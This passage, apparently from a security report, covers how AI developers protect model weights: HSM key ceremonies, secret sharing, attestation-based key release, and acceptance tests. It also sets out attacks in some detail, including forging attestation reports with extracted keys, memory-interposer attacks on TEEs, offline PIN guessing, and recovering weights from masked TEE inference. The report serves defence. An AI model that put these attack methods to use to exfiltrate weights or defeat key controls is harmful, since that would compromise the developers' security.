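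1. The company orders the HSM from the maker and compares its serial number and seals with a list that the maker sends separately.
2. Staff check the device's identity with a key that the maker installed at the factory. The device signs a random challenge, and the staff verify the signature.
3. They install the chosen firmware, record its exact version and set the oldest version the device will accept in future.
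4. They replace all default passwords, then set the guess limits and the number of people needed for each administrative task.
5. The device generates the key internally, with readable export permanently disabled. If the company wants a backup, the settings allow only an encrypted transfer to approved devices.
6. Witnesses record a fingerprint of the key, a short value that identifies the key without revealing it.
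7. Staff make the backup, restore it on a spare device, compare the fingerprints and seal the backup in numbered bags.

People in the field call the last three steps a key ceremony. Staff follow a written script, witnesses from other departments sign each page, and a camera records the room but not the keypad. This makes it hard for one person to secretly keep a copy of the key, because several others would have to overlook it.

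If staff generate the key first and disable export an hour later, nobody can prove that the key stayed inside the hardware during that hour. Importing a key from a laptop is worse, because the laptop may still hold a copy.

Witnesses to a key ceremony can confirm that people followed the script, but not that the device generated a random key. Smith and Weingart give the example of a company that issues digital certificates from a physically secure machine without knowing which key-generation software is installed. An attacker who had replaced that software could predict the keys. Staff therefore check the device and its firmware before the ceremony starts.

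### Secret sharing and threshold cryptography

A company can divide a backup among several people instead of trusting it to one. In *k*-of-*n* secret sharing, *n* people each hold a share, and any *k* of them can recover the secret together. Anyone with fewer than *k* shares learns nothing about the secret. In the design described earlier, where switches wear out, the same method makes the key unrecoverable once too few switches still work.

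A small 2-of-3 example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11. Suppose the secret is 7. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The three holders get *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its value at zero, which is 7. A holder who knows only *f*(1) = 10 learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits exactly one line through that point. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

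To use a key split by secret sharing, the holders must combine their shares, and the machine they use briefly holds the whole key. Malware on that machine could steal the key, however well the holders guarded their shares. They should therefore enter the shares directly into an HSM rather than a laptop.

Threshold cryptography never reassembles the key. Each device uses its own share to compute part of the answer, and only the partial answers come together. Suppose a private key *d* is the sum of three pieces, *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + *d*<sub>3</sub>, and decrypting a message requires raising a number *C* to the power *d*. Each device raises *C* to the power of its own piece, and another computer multiplies the results:

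*C*<sup>*d*<sub>1</sub></sup> × *C*<sup>*d*<sub>2</sub></sup> × *C*<sup>*d*<sub>3</sub></sup> = *C*<sup>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub> + *d*<sub>3</sub></sup> = *C*<sup>*d*</sup>.

This version needs all three devices, but other versions need only *k* of *n*. The devices should generate their pieces jointly, because a single machine that created the key and then split it would have held the whole key.

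With threshold cryptography, an attacker who breaks into one device gets only a share of the signing key. It helps less with weights because, although it protects the wrapping key in the same way, the server still receives the whole data key in readable form.

### Working through a 3-of-5 example

Suppose a company stores five shares on five devices and needs any three of them. Each device has its own random six-digit PIN and erases its share after ten wrong tries, so an attacker opens any one of them with probability 1 in 100,000, or 10<sup>−5</sup>. A thief who has stolen all five has to open at least three. There are ten ways to choose three devices out of five, so his chance is about

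10 × (10<sup>−5</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = 10<sup>−14</sup>,

or 1 in 100 trillion.

The calculation assumes that opening one device doesn't make it easier to open another. The table shows the risk if that assumption is wrong, and compares it with the risk from dishonest holders. The table uses a 1 in 1,000 chance that the thief knows a firmware flaw that opens every device from a given maker, and a 1% chance that each holder is dishonest. Both figures are invented for illustration.

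| Route to three shares | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Guessing five separate PINs | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Guessing one PIN that all five devices share | About 1 in 22,000 |
| A firmware flaw, with all five devices from one maker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Firmware flaws, with devices from three makers (two, two and one) | About 1 in 330,000 |
| At least three dishonest holders, acting independently | About 1 in 100,000 |

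If all five devices share a PIN, the thief can make nine guesses on each without locking any, which gives him 45 guesses at a million possible PINs. If the devices come from three makers, he needs flaws in two makers' products, and any two makers account for at least three of the devices.

The chance of guessing all the PINs adds almost nothing to the total risk, so buying devices from several makers reduces that risk far more than lengthening the PINs. Coinkite's *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4* offers some support for this. Coinkite's wallet protects its main secret with three chips from different makers, and Coinkite says the secret stayed safe when Donjon attacked one of them. Devices from different makers can still share a weakness. EUCLEAK affected products from several brands because they all used Infineon's software, so a company should ask which chip and cryptographic software each device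 contains.

Holders may not be independent either. If three of the five report to the same executive, a single order, bribe or threat might be enough to collect three shares. A company should choose holders from different departments and locations, and limit who knows their names.

The threshold also affects the risk of losing the key. The next table again assumes a 1% chance that each holder is dishonest and a 5% chance that each share is lost.

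| Shares needed | Chance that dishonest holders can recover the key | Chance that the company loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.000005% | 2.3% |

Three of five is a sensible compromise under these assumptions. A company that can retrain the model or has another independent backup could choose four of five.

When a holder leaves, the company should issue new shares to all current holders and destroy the old ones. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, but three old shares can still recover the key unless the company has changed it.

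### Keeping the guess limit on backups

A backup without a guess limit lets a thief get around the limit on the original. Suppose an HSM allows ten tries at a random eight-digit PIN, which gives a thief a 1 in 10 million chance. The company also saves the wrapping key in a file, encrypted under the same PIN. A thief who copies that file can guess offline, without access to the HSM. At a thousand guesses a second, he can try all 100 million PINs in about 28 hours.

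The safest backup is usually a second HSM, kept in another building, with the same guess limits and at least as much physical protection. The company can also encrypt the backup under a random 256-bit recovery key and divide that key into shares. A key that long needs no guess limit, but the shares need good safes and trustworthy holders.

Restoring a backup can also give an attacker fresh guesses if the restored device starts its count of wrong guesses at zero. A company can prevent this by requiring several people to approve every restoration and by making sure the backup contains no key material protected only by the PIN.

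PIN resets need guess limits too. If one administrator can reset everyone else's PIN, an attacker will try to guess or steal that administrator's credential instead. The Tangem card was an extreme case because its reset command didn't count failed attempts. Donjon recommended that the firmware check the recovery state at several points and, if the owner has switched recovery off, refuse any reset that doesn't include the old password.

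A company should disable recovery features it doesn't need and ask the maker whether the setting blocks the underlying command or only hides it from ordinary users. If it keeps any of these features, it can add up the attacker's chances of getting in by each route. If the PIN gives him a 1 in 10 million chance and the reset credential 1 in 10,000, his overall chance is about 1 in 10,000, and a longer PIN won't noticeably reduce it.

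Backups can also fail because a holder loses a card, a safe floods, or the maker stops selling hardware that can read the backup. A yearly practice restore on a spare device will catch most of these problems while the original still works.

### Acceptance tests

Before an HSM receives a real key, the company should test identical units with dummy keys. It needs several units because some tests may lock a device permanently.

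| Test | What the testers do | Result that signals failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Interrupt the power at many different moments during wrong attempts | The device accepts more wrong attempts in total than its limit |
| State restoration | Save all data stored outside the device, use up some tries, then put the old data back | The number of remaining tries goes up |
| Firmware downgrade | Offer the device an older version with a valid signature | The device installs it and can still use its keys |
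| Lockout | Use up the tries, then restart the device, change its clock and try its other interfaces | The device checks another guess before the lockout should end |
| Recovery | Try to restore the backup with one holder too few, then with enough | Too few holders succeed, enough holders fail, or one person can reset the guess count alone |

The testers should run the power and lockout tests on every command that accepts a PIN or password, including features the company doesn't plan to use. Otherwise they could miss a flaw like the one in Tangem's unused communication feature. The clock matters on devices that use delays, because an attacker who can move it forward may be able to skip the wait.

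Interrupting the power at random moments can miss a flaw that gives an attacker uncounted guesses. If testers try 300 random moments and the device still counts every guess, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such moments cause a problem. An attacker can search for one of those moments and then use it for every guess. The testers should therefore interrupt the power at small time steps throughout the PIN check. They should also ask the maker to confirm in writing that the device saves the new count before it checks the PIN.

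They should also check that failed logins by one user don't lock out every administrator, because a saboteur could exploit that.

Few AI companies can test for side channels or laser faults themselves, but they can hire a laboratory to do it. Equipment for the published attacks cost from less than $5,000 to about $250,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The company should choose a laboratory that the maker doesn't pay, give it the exact firmware and settings that will go into service, and ask it to attack the guess limit as well as the key. The company should also repeat its own tests on each firmware update before installing it on the HSM that holds the real key.

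## Releasing the weight key to inference servers

An HSM that passes its acceptance tests still needs a way to decide which servers may have the data key. A PIN doesn't work because servers may restart when nobody is there to enter it. Published designs instead use attestation, which releases the key based on a server's hardware and the software it runs. This is much safer than a stored password, but in autumn 2025 researchers showed that someone with cheap equipment and access to a server's memory slots could defeat attestation.

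### Why a PIN fails on an unattended server

Suppose an inference server crashes at night when no operator is present. To load the model again, it needs the data key, and the HSM requires a random six-digit PIN, with a limit of ten wrong tries. The company has saved the PIN in a file on the server so that it can restart unattended. An intruder who takes over the server can read the file and enter the correct PIN on the first try, so the guess limit doesn't stop him. A random 256-bit password in the same file wouldn't stop him either.

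Storing the password elsewhere doesn't help much. If the server fetches it from a password store, it needs a credential for the store, and the intruder can read that instead. If the company builds the password into the inference program, anyone with a copy of the program can extract it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore rule out putting any of the model owner's secrets in the program that loads the weights. A TPM can refuse to decrypt the password unless the computer has started the expected software, but the password then adds little to the protection the software check already provides.

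*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), NIST's draft report IR 8320E, describes a prototype that releases a model's key after attestation. To keep the setup simple, the prototype stores the key broker's administrator name and password in an unencrypted file for the program that runs the model. A setup script uses the same credentials to create the rule for releasing the key. In a real deployment, an intruder who found the file could try to write a more permissive rule. The draft warns against storing secrets this way in production.

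### One release, step by step

The following steps combine the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, from the leading maker of AI accelerators.

1. The server starts a TEE and loads the inference program into it. The program generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private half inside the TEE.
2. The program contacts the key broker, the service that decides whether to release the data key. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
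3. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, the temporary public key, an identifier for the machine and measurements of its software. A measurement is a digest that changes if anyone alters the software. The accelerator signs its own report on its firmware and security settings.
4. The broker, or a separate verifier that it trusts, checks both reports against a list of approved hardware and software.
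5. If everything matches, the HSM decrypts the data key with the wrapping key.
6. The broker encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it to the server.
7. The program decrypts the data key, uses it to decrypt the weights, and loads them into the protected memory of the processor and accelerator.
8. The broker records the machine, the software, the model version and the time.

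Each check stops a different trick.

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Fresh challenge | An old report could pass as a new one, even if someone had altered the machine since |
| Manufacturer's signature | An attacker could write a false report on an ordinary computer |
| Software measurements | A server could run a modified program that sends the weights elsewhere |
| Firmware version and settings | A machine with a known flaw, or with debugging switched on, could get the key |
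| Revocation list | A machine could pass with an attestation key that the manufacturer knows to be stolen |
| Accelerator report | The program could load the weights into an accelerator whose protection was off |
| Encryption to the temporary public key | Someone who passed on a genuine server's report could read the data key that came back |

The last check works only if the public key is part of the signed report. Otherwise an attacker between the server and the broker could forward the genuine report with his own public key attached.

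The software measurement shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* points out that if reviewers approve a program that can export weights, it can still export them after attestation. An attacker could also break into the machine that builds the program and add an export function, so that the company puts the malicious version on its approved list.

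Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, which always produces exactly the same program from the same source code. Two teams can then review the code, build it on separate machines and approve the measurement only if their results match. The attacker would have to corrupt both machines in the same way, or corrupt a tool that both teams use.

The log in step 8 can reveal a theft, though it doesn't prevent one. If it shows that a server received a key without having restarted, the company should find out why. The company should send the log to a machine that the broker's administrators can't change, because the log is also meant to detect theft by them.

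### Protecting the broker

In NIST's prototype, a key management system hands the data key to the broker, which encrypts it for the server. A dishonest or compromised broker could therefore copy every key it handles. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) proposes a file format that encrypts each matrix of weights under a separate data key and includes signed release rules in the model file, but it assumes that the broker is trustworthy and leaves its protection out of scope. For frontier weights, the broker needs about as much protection as the HSM.

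A company with a programmable HSM could use it as the broker. The HSM would check the attestation reports and encrypt the data key for the server, so that no other machine could read the key in transit. Fortanix (2025), a data security company, announced a product with NVIDIA that combines processor and accelerator attestation with "HSM-gated key release". The announcement is evidence that vendors sell such combinations, but not that these products resist attack. Custom code in an HSM can also contain mistakes, as the Tangem card's firmware did.

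Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- **A cloud provider's key service.** This is the most convenient choice, and some providers support attestation rules directly. But the provider can technically use the key, and so can anyone who takes over an account that may edit the rules.
- **The model owner's own machine.** The cloud account no longer controls the key. In exchange, the owner has to secure a network connection and write software that checks attestation reports correctly, which is difficult.
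- **The TEE that runs the model.** The key never leaves the protected area, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, though, so the key service has to run without interruption and keep the key in encrypted memory.

A power failure that stopped every copy of such a TEE would destroy the key, so the company would still need a backup. It could keep the backup in an HSM that administrators unlock with smart cards and PINs. Guess limits are useful there because people type the PINs, so the PINs don't have to be stored on a server. The same applies to an HSM that a person must unlock each time it starts.

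For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the weights. Two administrators can connect the HSM, unlock it, release one key and disconnect it again. While the HSM is disconnected, an intruder on the network has no key service to attack. This suits a model that the company has withdrawn from use, but it is impractical for a popular model because its servers restart too often.

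### Four published designs compared

The four designs use the same basic exchange but differ in who sets the rules, which hardware must produce a report, and how much they have been tested. None of them releases the data key in return for a PIN.

| Design | Who sets the release rules | Hardware that attests | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | The model owner | A TEE on the processor, the accelerator or both | A design paper |
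| NVIDIA | The model provider | Processor and accelerator | A reference architecture for NVIDIA's hardware |
| Bartock and colleagues | The operators of the broker and the key management system, separately | Processor only | A working prototype with a small model |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The model builder and the key's custodian, jointly | Processor, and accelerator if the rules require it | A preview specification, code and tests |

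NVIDIA's architecture is for a model provider whose customers run the model on their own premises. The provider encrypts the weights and writes the release rules, and the customer operates the machines. According to NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, the provider leaves interactive administrator access out of the inference software, and any emergency access needs separate approval. Changes to the software can change its measurements, so the provider has to update the release rules at the same time. Otherwise, the servers won't get a key the next time they start.

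NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* also lists what a related design for software containers does not protect against. A flaw in the inference program can still expose the weights. The customer, who controls the machines, can also refuse to run the model or shut it down at any time, which attestation can't prevent.

The NIST prototype runs inside an Intel TEE on Microsoft's cloud and uses no accelerators. Its encrypted model is small and estimates whether a patient is at high risk of diabetes. The prototype is evidence that the sequence of messages works, but not that it works for terabytes of weights spread over many accelerators.

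Its best idea is to apply two policies before releasing the key. The broker checks the attestation result against the first, and the key management system then applies its own. If different people control the two policies, a dishonest administrator needs an accomplice to get the key released improperly.

The draft's text requires machines to have up-to-date firmware, but its sample policy mistakenly sets that check to "false". A company that used the policy unchanged might release its key to a machine whose firmware still had a flaw that the manufacturer had already fixed.

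### Weight Custody Manifest and its tests

OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software, released the Weight Custody Manifest as an open standard in September 2026. Like NVIDIA's architecture, it is meant for weights that leave the developer's own data centres. A manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence a server needs in order to unlock them. The model builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it.

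The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest is correct. If it accepted any manifest with valid signatures, an attacker could write one that approved his own software, sign it with his own keys and submit it with his request.

The public test suite contains 91 conformance checks across four levels. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* gives the counts as 32, 37, 12 and 10, and all 91 pass. But the checks test only the logic of the reference code. They use synthetic evidence and certificates, and they don't verify the cryptographic signatures of accelerators. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, who wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, describes the suite as a self-test, not an independent certification.

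Siddique also ran a small public example in which the broker released a placeholder key for the approved software measurement and refused when he changed the measurement. The example was an ordinary Python program, without a TEE or any model weights. It confirms that the code compares measurements correctly, but it doesn't show that the key is safe from a thief who has a server.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange in a separate hardware demonstration on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Help Net Security. It also says two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. The hardware run is better evidence that the protocol works with real chips than the 91 checks are, but it comes from the vendor and wasn't an attempt to break the protection. A company that wants to use the standard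 would have to repeat the run on its own machines and then hire someone to attack them.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the TEEs that these designs depend on. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker needs control of the server's ordinary software and physical access to install the interposer. A cloud operator already has both, and a repair technician or a supplier could get them.

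| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | Affected TEEs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory on Intel; hidden changes to a protected program on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys from Intel machines, and other secret keys from programs inside the TEEs |

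A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and worked with others on TEE.fail, which matters most for new servers because it works on DDR5, the current type of memory.

To protect large amounts of memory at high speed, the TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. The chips also can't reliably detect when someone has put old encrypted data back, so the rollback problem applies to working memory too.

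Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Programmers can make their software leak less through repeated values, but this slows it down. A full fix requires new chips that encrypt the same value in memory differently each time and detect old data. Until then, a company has to protect the servers with locked cages, cameras and inspections of the memory slots.

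Even RAND's weakest attackers could afford these attacks, but they lack the skill and access required. The equipment for WireTap and TEE.fail would also be hard to hide in a busy data centre, but an attacker may not have to take it there, because he can buy a server of the same type and extract its attestation key at home.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker with that key can request a challenge from the broker, as any server would. He then writes a report that includes the challenge, the measurements of the approved software and a public key of his own, and signs it with the stolen attestation key. Because the challenge is fresh, the signature is valid and the measurements are on the approved list, the broker encrypts the data key with his public key. He can then decrypt the data key on an unprotected machine and, if he also has the encrypted weight files, use it to decrypt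 the weights.

A report signed with an extracted key is well formed, so checking it more carefully doesn't help. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorised or extracted by an attacker. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

An accelerator report makes the forgery harder because a different chip has to sign it, but it is not a complete defence. TEE.fail showed that forged Intel reports also undermine confidential computing on NVIDIA's accelerators, because it relies on the processor's TEE being genuine.

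It would help more if the broker released the key only to machines on a list of the company's own. An attacker would then have to extract a key from one of, say, 10,000 registered machines inside a guarded building, rather than from any genuine Intel server he could keep at home. Bartock and colleagues note that attestation reports include a unique platform identifier, which the broker can compare with the list. The broker should take this identifier from the manufacturer's certificate for the attestation key, since an attacker who has extracted the key can forge the rest of the report.

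The list doesn't stop the operator of a registered machine, so a developer that runs its best model in a rented data centre still has to trust the people who can open the servers.

### Limits by machine, time and model version

The broker can also restrict what each approved server may request. Suppose a company has 10,000 servers, and only 200 of them run its most capable internal model. If the broker releases that model's data key only to those 200, an intruder who takes over one of the other 9,800 can't get that key.

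The software measurement alone won't enforce this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loading program that can run many different models, so servers with different jobs may have identical measurements. The company therefore needs a separate data key for each model version and a rule for which machines may receive each key. Separate wrapping keys also help, because a compromised wrapping key then exposes fewer models. In Zhu and colleagues' proposed format, a server with the master key could decrypt every matrix in the file. Separate matrix keys therefore limit what a server can read only if the broker withholds the master key.

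Limiting when and how often the broker releases a key makes theft easier to notice. The broker might release the internal model's key only during working hours, or at most three times a day to each machine. An attacker who controls an approved server and can extract the key from its TEE still needs only one release. But if he has to request it during working hours, while staff are watching the log, they have a better chance of noticing and shutting down the server before he can copy out terabytes of weights.

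A limit on key releases that works in normal operation can cause an outage after a mass restart. If 10,000 servers each load a model once a day, the broker normally handles about 417 releases an hour. A company-wide cap of 1,000 an hour is more than twice that rate, but if a power failure restarts all 10,000 servers at once, the last of them would wait ten hours for a key.

The company will be tempted to switch the cap off in an emergency. An attacker who can cause a power failure, or just crash many servers, could then request the key while the cap is off and the log is full of legitimate requests.

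Separate limits for each machine work much better for mass restarts. With three releases per machine per day, all 10,000 servers can restart at once, using one release each. A server that keeps crashing will exhaust its allowance, so the company also needs a way to grant more. Two people could approve extra releases for named machines for one hour, without changing the rules for the other machines. The broker should count only requests that pass attestation. Otherwise, an outsider could use up a server's allowance by sending false requests.

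The broker may lose power in the same failure. If its HSM needs two administrators to unlock it, somebody has to reach them before any server can load a model. A second HSM at another site reduces the delay, as long as both enforce the same limits. The company should rehearse the unlocking, because administrators woken at night are likely to mistype their PINs, and a card that erases itself after three wrong tries would make the outage longer.

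### Withdrawing access

A company can withdraw a server's access by removing it from the approved list, and it should remove old software versions too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack in which someone runs a retired version of the inference program because it has a known flaw. If that version's measurement is still on the list, the broker gives it the key, and the attacker uses the flaw to steal the key.

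Removing a server from the list affects only future key releases. A server that already has the model in memory can keep running it until it restarts, possibly for weeks. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the server to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If a renewal fails and the authorisation runs out, the server must stop answering requests and wipe the key. It should also clear the decrypted weights, because they work without the key.

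Longer authorisations let servers keep working through longer outages, but they make withdrawal slower. If an authorisation lasts for time *L* and the server renews it every *r*, the server can keep working for at least *L* − *r* after the broker fails. After the company withdraws permission, the server may continue for up to *L*.

| Authorisation lasts | Server renews every | Broker outage the server can survive | Longest delay after withdrawal |
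|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | At least 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | At least 23 hours | 24 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | At least 6 days | 7 days |

For a dangerous model on a few servers, one hour is reasonable. A large public service would probably choose a day, because an hour-long broker failure would otherwise stop every server and cause a mass restart when the broker came back.

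Temporary authorisation works only if the server enforces the expiry. The Agentic AI Foundation article says the server needs a suitable source of time, since an operator who could set its clock back might keep using an expired authorisation. It also cautions that a software record of a key being wiped doesn't by itself prove that the key has left memory.

An attacker who has already copied the decrypted weights can still run them even if the company removes the server from the list, destroys the wrapping key and has the manufacturer revoke the attestation key.

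If the thief copied only the encrypted files, the company has more to gain by destroying the data key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store encrypted weights for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. If the company destroys every copy of the data key and of any wrapping key that can recover it, the key can't leak later, though someone could still break the encryption. The company must first re-encrypt its own copy of the weights under a new data key, or it will lose the model too.

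## Keeping weights secret while the model runs

After the HSM releases the data key, the safety of the weights depends on the machines that run the model. Involving the HSM in every calculation would avoid this, but HSMs are far too slow for that.

### Why an HSM can't handle every token

Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 50 billion of these active weights, stored at one byte each. Its processors have to read 50 GB to produce one token, so writing 30 tokens a second for one user takes

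50 GB × 30 = 1,500 GB per second,

or 1.5 TB a second.

An HSM that decrypted the weights again for every token would take about 83 minutes per token at the 10 MB a second assumed earlier. A much faster HSM would still be too slow, because a plug-in card can't receive data faster than its slot delivers it. Researchers at Georgia Tech tested *CloakLM* on servers whose accelerator slots carry 32 GB a second in each direction. Moving 50 GB through such a slot takes about 1.6 seconds, so even an HSM that decrypted instantly would be 47 times too slow.

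Servers usually process requests from many users together and read the weights once for the whole group. This produces more tokens per read, but every user would still wait at least 1.6 seconds for each token.

The HSM could instead approve each token without handling the weights, but that would quickly exhaust a use limit. The wearout hardware for phones allows 91,250 uses, which would last about 46 days if 2,000 servers each loaded the model once a day. If every token counted as a use and the service wrote 10,000 tokens a second, they would last about nine seconds. A year at that rate would take about 315 billion uses, and a limit that high would hardly restrict anyone. Approving tokens also wouldn't protect the weights, since a thief who copied them from the server's memory could run them elsewhere without the HSM.

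### Where the decrypted weights sit

When a server starts, it typically decrypts the weights in its main processor's memory and sends them over a link to the accelerators, which keep them in their own fast memory. A large model needs many accelerators, which exchange intermediate results over other links. The weights stay in the accelerators' memory until the server stops running the model, so an attacker who fails to copy them can try again later.

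A TEE's access control keeps out other software, but not someone who connects equipment to the memory or the wiring, so encryption matters too. The table summarises what NVIDIA's H100 accelerator and its successor, the B100, encrypt, according to the ETH Zurich study *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

| Place | H100 | B100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor's memory | Encrypted by the processor's TEE | The same |
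| Link from processor to accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator's memory | Access control only | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Unprotected | Encrypted |
| Network between servers | Needs separate encryption | The same |

*CloakLM* contradicts this on two points. It describes both generations as leaving the accelerator's memory unencrypted, because encryption would slow every read too much, and as encrypting the links between accelerators. A company should ask NVIDIA to state in writing which memory and links the exact product encrypts, rather than rely on either paper.

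Encrypting memory does not fully protect the weights, because the TEE attacks of autumn 2025 worked on encrypted memory modules. The processor also has to decrypt the weights before multiplying by them, so they are always readable somewhere inside the chip.

Protection also has to cover every machine that holds part of the model. According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's technology can protect at most one rack of accelerators as a unit, the Vera Rubin NVL72. Traffic between racks needs its own encryption, and an attacker can exploit even one server that lacks a TEE.

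### What TEEs cost in speed

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much TEEs slow down Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They tested versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on Intel processors, and also tested the smallest on a 94 GB H100 rented from Microsoft's cloud.

| TEE | Hardware | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | One Xeon Gold 6530 processor | 4.8–6.2% |
| Intel TDX | One Xeon Gold 6530 processor | 5.5–10.7% |
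| Intel TDX | Two Xeon Gold 6530 processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| Intel SGX | Two Xeon Gold 6530 processors | Up to 230% |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | One H100 | 4.4–7.5% |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX protects a whole virtual machine, which makes TDX easier to use but slightly slower. Both slow the model much more when it runs across two processors, because the link between the processors encrypts everything that crosses it and the software often puts data in the wrong processor's memory. The 70-billion-parameter model needed two processors, and with TDX it took more than 200 milliseconds per token, the researchers' threshold for keeping up with a human reader.

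On the H100, most of the slowdown came from encrypting data sent to the accelerator and from starting each calculation. The slowdown shrank with longer inputs and larger batches of requests, because the accelerator then did more arithmetic for each transfer.

A 7% loss is acceptable for an asset as valuable as frontier weights. A company that needs 2,000 servers without TEEs would need about 2,151 with them. But the H100 result comes from a small model on one accelerator, and a frontier model needs many. Chrapek and colleagues cite a transfer rate of 3 GB a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB a second without the protection. A model that constantly exchanges data between machines could therefore lose far more than 7%. Chrapek and colleagues also expect the B100's memory encryption to add noticeable overhead, though they couldn't rent one to measure it.

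Intel provided hardware and funding for the study, which found that TEEs on Intel processors could be cheaper than a confidential H100 for small models and small batches of requests. The study's code and settings are public, so others can check the results. A company running a frontier model would need to repeat the measurements on its own cluster.

### Keeping only part of the secret in a TEE

Some developers want to run their models on customers' machines, where the accelerator may have no TEE. In one family of designs, an ordinary accelerator does most of the arithmetic using scrambled weights, and a TEE on the main processor keeps the secret needed to use them. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that a shortcut that makes these designs fast also lets an attacker recover the weights.

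They studied a design called TransLinkGuard. It works in four steps:

1. The owner shuffles the weights into a secret order before delivering the model, and stores that order in the TEE.
2. During inference, the TEE takes the intermediate values that the model has computed so far and adds random numbers, called a mask. It then shuffles the result to match the weights.
3. The accelerator multiplies the masked values by the shuffled weights.
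4. The TEE subtracts the effect of the mask, which leaves the correct result.

Without the mask, anyone watching the data could compare the values before and after shuffling and work out the secret order. If *x* stands for the intermediate values, *m* for the mask and *W* for a matrix of weights, then leaving out the shuffling, the accelerator computes

(*x* + *m*)*W* = *xW* + *mW*,

and the TEE has to subtract *mW*. But computing *mW* for a fresh mask takes as much work as computing *xW*, the job that the TEE wanted to hand over. For LLaMA-3 8B, another Meta model, it takes over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token across the model's 32 layers.

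The shortcut is to prepare a few masks in advance. With ten masks *n*<sub>1</sub> to *n*<sub>10</sub>, the TEE computes their effects *n*<sub>1</sub>*W* to *n*<sub>10</sub>*W* once, when it starts. For each use it picks ten random multipliers and mixes the masks:

*m* = *a*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>10</sub>*n*<sub>10</sub>.

The same multipliers applied to the stored effects give *mW*. This cuts the time per layer from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

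The mixed masks look random but always leave part of the data unmasked. Suppose the TEE masks three numbers at a time and has prepared only two masks, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Any mix of them has zero in the third position, so the third value always goes out unmasked. Other pairs of masks make the gap harder to see, but two masks can never cover all three dimensions. In LLaMA-3 8B the TEE masks 14,336 numbers at a time, and ten prepared masks leave 14,326 dimensions uncovered. An attacker who collects enough masked outputs can work out which dimensions the masks cover and filter them out.

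Cryptographers have long called this kind of mistake key reuse. A random mask hides a message perfectly if the sender uses it only once, but each reuse gives an eavesdropper another masked message to compare.

The attacker must control the machine outside the TEE, feed chosen values into the TEE and record its outputs, but he doesn't need a flaw in the TEE itself. Saini and colleagues measured how long it takes to recover the secrets of one layer when the TEE uses ten prepared masks.

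| Model | Uses of the TEE needed | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

Reconstructing all 32 layers of LLaMA-3 8B would take a little over three hours at 6.2 minutes per layer. The reconstructed model scored the same as the original on a set of maths problems. It ran at 240 tokens a second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer had to wait for the TEE.

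The researchers attacked a simulation of the design, not a commercial product, and they added the prepared masks themselves because they considered the design too slow without them. A product that uses fresh masks would resist this attack. But the weakness of prepared masks comes from the algebra, so better hardware wouldn't remove it.

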